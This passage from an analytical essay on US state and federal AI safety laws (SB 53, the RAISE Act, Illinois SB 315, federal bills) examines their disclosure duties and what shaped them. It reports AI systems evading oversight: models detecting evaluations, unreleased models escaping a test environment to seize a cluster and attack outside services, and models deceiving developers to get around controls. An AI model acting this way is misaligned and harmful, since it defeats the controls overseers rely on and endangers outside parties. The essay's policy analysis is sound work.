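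The final report also listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Models could often detect when they were being evaluated. Some of this evidence had appeared in the three months since the draft, and much of it came from documents that companies had chosen to publish.

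Wiener rewrote his new bill in July to include the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Its main duties are:

- **Frameworks.** Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it.
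- **Incidents.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- **Internal models.** The large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.
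- **Whistleblowers.** Developers may not punish certain safety staff for reporting a serious danger, even if nobody has broken the law.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

SB 53 passes the test because California adopted a measure, though it did less well on the other two parts. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents, and the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. This gives the state a fixed date for reconsidering the law. But the bill gave neither agency money for this work, so they have to find it elsewhere. Work on CalCompute begins only if the legislature funds it.

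The legislature also did not set a trigger of its own. Companies decide which capabilities would be dangerous and how they would respond, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own plan, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. However, a company can weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The parts of SB 1047 that survived are the ones its critics in Congress had liked all along:

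| Part of SB 1047 | Critics' view in August 2024 | In SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | In favour | Yes |
| CalCompute | In favour | Yes, if funded |
| Public reporting | In favour | Yes |
| Liability when others misuse a model | Against | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Against | No |

No one had needed another year of evidence to agree on the first three rows, but Wiener had put them in the same bill as the last two, and the governor had to sign or reject the whole bill. With a narrower bill in 2024, officials could have started receiving information a year earlier. AI's time horizon more than triples in a year at METR's older growth rate and grows tenfold at the recent one, so the same delay would leave officials much further behind today.

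The evidence of danger grew during the year of study, yet SB 53 was milder than SB 1047. If thin evidence had been the only obstacle to SB 1047, stronger evidence should have made a law like it easier to pass. One explanation is that the evidence was still inconclusive, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged, and that disclosure was the right response to it. Another is that Newsom cared more about what the rules demanded than about the evidence for them. In 2024 he had objected to rules that applied only to the biggest models, yet SB 53 has the same limit. He probably minded this less once the rules mostly required companies to publish documents.

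Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence base for future regulation. This is a good description, but the plan will work only if someone uses the evidence.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill set fines for developers of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it. She signed the original that December, and legislators agreed to make her changes the following year. She signed the changes on 27 March 2026.

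New York's amended RAISE Act is largely the same as California's law. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If that office can revise reporting requirements by rule, the state could respond to new evidence without passing another law.

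Illinois went further than either. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
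| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the state senate, sets out how the audits would work. A company would hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest and provide unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in redacted form. The auditor would report whether the company had followed the law and its own framework, and the company would publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor's access would address part of the problem that redactions caused in METR's review of Anthropic. But the auditor would be checking compliance, and a company could comply fully while its research sped up tenfold.

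The dates may be a bigger weakness. Illinois companies have until 2028 to arrange their first audits, and under the Senate's version the state doesn't publish its first summary of incidents until January 2029. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, auditors will still be learning their job when the research they should worry about accelerates. If progress is slow, a start in 2028 leaves plenty of time. Legislators could have prepared for faster progress by requiring earlier audits if companies reported a certain level of automation.

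The Illinois legislature took much of its law from the other two states, so the three laws shouldn't be counted as separate judgments about AI. The final version, *Public Act 104-0538*, has the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. A shared definition is easier for companies, but if it leaves out something important, all three laws will leave it out.

### What the laws reveal about automated research

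The laws don't require companies to report most of what CSET wanted to know. California's SB 53 doesn't require any of the three indicators that CSET rated highest: performance on long tasks, the measured pace of a company's research, and researchers' own impressions. Neither do New York's rules, which require the same frameworks and transparency reports, or Illinois's, which cover frameworks, audits and incidents. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress also found that neither California nor New York required any disclosure specific to automated research.

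The summaries of risk from internal models come closest. If a company studied whether its unreleased AI might escape control while doing research, it would have to tell the state what it found. Officials would then know something about models the public has never seen. But the company decides how to assess the risk, and the state keeps the summary confidential. The summary is also about danger, so a company could honestly report that the risk was low without mentioning that AI now ran most of its experiments.

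In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require an injury or death. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, to which the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Legislators may have defined incidents this narrowly to avoid receiving too many trivial reports, but they also excluded the near misses from which safety engineers in other industries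 learn most.

The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. CSET wanted protection for people who report research that is alarming but legal. SB 53 protects such reports, but only from employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that AI had taken over her team's research would probably not qualify unless she also worked on safety. California's older law would protect her if she reported a crime, but automating research is not a crime.

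Officials are only partly to blame for these omissions. The first of these laws came before CSET's January 2026 workshop report, and even the Institute for Progress thinks companies should voluntarily share data on the pace of their research. Legislators have required transparency about safety practices, which advisers agree on, but disclosures that would help establish when automated research arrives are still optional.

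### Washington

Lofgren welcomed the veto of SB 1047 partly because she thought the matter belonged to the federal government. Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance", she said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Nearly two years later, when the Institute for Progress reviewed federal proposals to make AI companies more open about their internal models, it was still describing bills:

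| Bill | Introduced | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | Stronger protection for staff who report dangers or security weaknesses |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | June 2026 | Reports about dangerous abilities in internal models |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Confidential risk summaries for the Commerce Department, and incident reports within 72 hours |

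Lofgren was in the House minority and couldn't have passed a law by herself. Still, if California had taken her advice to leave the matter to Washington, the matter would have stayed unsettled for two years.

The FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules resemble those of the states, though the bill also goes beyond disclosure. The AI Incident Reporting Act is more interesting because it mentions automated research directly. Companies would have to report an internal model that "when unprompted" had shown it could "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI. If Congress passed the bill, this would be a proper trigger.

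The words "when unprompted" could make the trigger nearly useless. Anthropic's AI probably helped to double the pace of the company's progress, but presumably mostly by doing what researchers asked. If companies only have to report when a model starts speeding up research on its own initiative, research could accelerate enormously without officials receiving any reports. If Congress removed those words, several companies might have to report on the first day. Officials would learn more from a regular figure for how much faster research was going than from either version of the trigger.

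The AI Safety Institute that Newsom was relying on has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is the obvious body to gather the missing information, but advisers agree that it needs more money. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, recommended $50 million to $100 million a year. The Institute for Progress wants to expand CAISI's staff to 184, on a budget of $84 million, and considers this a minimum. The institute would also put some of those staff inside AI companies to watch major research projects, and give CAISI a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet.

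The same report judged that the US government lacked the institutions to track technical signs of full automation, advise leaders on how to respond, or coordinate their decisions. A centre that can't afford to find out how fast AI research is moving meets only part of the test. Two organisations with different politics suggest similar sums, which supports the idea that people can agree on cheap measures without agreeing on what AI will do.

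### Did the advice change anything?

A state may require disclosure after a think tank recommends it, but the recommendation may not have caused the requirement. Much advice is also private and leaves no record. Public comments on proposed federal rules are an exception, because agencies publish them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the evidence each comment cited.

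Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues contrast this with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. Outside experts evidently do give officials research. But only about 38 organisations, spread across several sectors, accounted for more than half of all self-citations, so much of the evidence comes from a few organisations with an interest in promoting it.

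Tran and colleagues couldn't measure whether any of this evidence changed a decision, because many of the proposals hadn't led to a regulation. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, especially those from well-funded groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

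The remaining third aren't all successes for the commenters, since an agency may have changed a rule for some other reason. Comments can matter, though, as other research finds that businesses have an outsized influence on final rules. The 854 rules weren't specifically about AI, and bills in a state legislature follow a different process, but the finding is still a useful warning to any think tank that counts how often officials mention it.

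The text of SB 53 is better evidence. The California Legislature opened the bill with findings, one of which repeats a principle from the California report word for word. Others praise the report's recommendations and refer to its account of growing capabilities. Wiener also rewrote the bill within weeks of the report's publication, so the report very probably shaped the law. This is the best-documented case of officials acting after advisers told them that experts disagree about the pace of AI.

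Those advisers weren't from CSET, though. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, who led the report, were among the academics who had called for evidence-based AI policy. Critics thought that demand would encourage delay, but in this case it helped to produce a law within four months. Helen Toner was one of 24 people who reviewed the March draft, which gave her a chance to influence it but doesn't show that she did. CSET published the report making its full case in January 2026, after Newsom signed SB 53 and Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, so it can't have affected either decision.

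The AI Incident Reporting Act is a more plausible example of CSET's influence. Its sponsors introduced it five months after CSET's report, and it includes wording on the report's subject, automated research. But many other people were discussing that subject by then, including the companies doing the research. No public evidence links CSET's way of presenting uncertainty to that bill, to the veto or to any of the state laws.

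Officials also gave reasons other than uncertainty about how fast AI is improving. Lofgren and Kelly were unsure which safeguards worked, and Lofgren also doubted that the worst dangers were real. Newsom came closest to citing uncertainty about the pace of progress in 2024, when he asked for an analysis of AI's trajectory. Legislators who wanted to act usually cited the speed of AI progress. SB 53's findings describe the frontier as "rapidly evolving", and according to a statement that MultiState quotes in support of California's role, policymakers "must act with haste" because of the rapid pace.

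A background paper for a California State Assembly hearing is an exception. It described the risks from frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment but possibly catastrophic, and asked legislators how to weigh them. This fairly states the problem that uncertainty-first advice is supposed to solve. The paper was meant to prepare legislators for a discussion, so it shows that they were considering the problem but not how any of them resolved it.

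### Other reasons officials had

Lobbying is the most obvious rival explanation for the veto. The industry fought SB 1047 with what Brice called an intense campaign, and Google and Mozilla were among the opponents. The lobbying doesn't mean that doubts about the evidence were only a pretext, since Lofgren had detailed objections and supported parts of the bill. But the two were hard to separate. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), an industry appeal, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited the letter from members of Congress. Wiener rejected any suggestion that his bill lacked empirical support, in a statement published by the California State Senate. The governor could have written the same veto message to please the industry or because he sincerely found the evidence too thin.

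New York is a rough comparison. The evidence of danger was stronger by the end of 2025 than at the time of the veto, but Hochul still scaled back the RAISE Act after companies lobbied her. Lobbying, or a wish to match California's rules so that companies wouldn't face different ones in each state, therefore explains the milder law better than a lack of evidence does. But this is only one case, and the lobbying may not have caused her decision.

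Party loyalty explains little about California, where Democrats wrote SB 1047, opposed it and vetoed it. It may explain more about the split between the states and Washington. All three governors who signed these laws are Democrats, and New York's law followed a White House executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding. When Newsom signed SB 53, he stressed the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar laws and told reporters that many of them were "captive to special interests". Both men gave federal inaction as a reason for acting, and that reason would apply equally if everyone agreed on the pace of AI.

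The Hugging Face attack happened in July, too late to explain most of this. California and New York had already finished their laws, and the AI Incident Reporting Act dates from June. Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 by 6 July, when Pritzker signed it. The attack could have influenced the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in July, but a bill of that size usually takes more than a few weeks to write. The attack is more likely to affect later votes, because legislators can now cite it when someone calls these dangers hypothetical.

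Public opinion leaned slightly towards caution before any of these decisions. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians cited in the California report, 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. This concern may have made it easier for Newsom to sign a law in 2025, but it can't explain why he vetoed one in 2024, because it predated both decisions.
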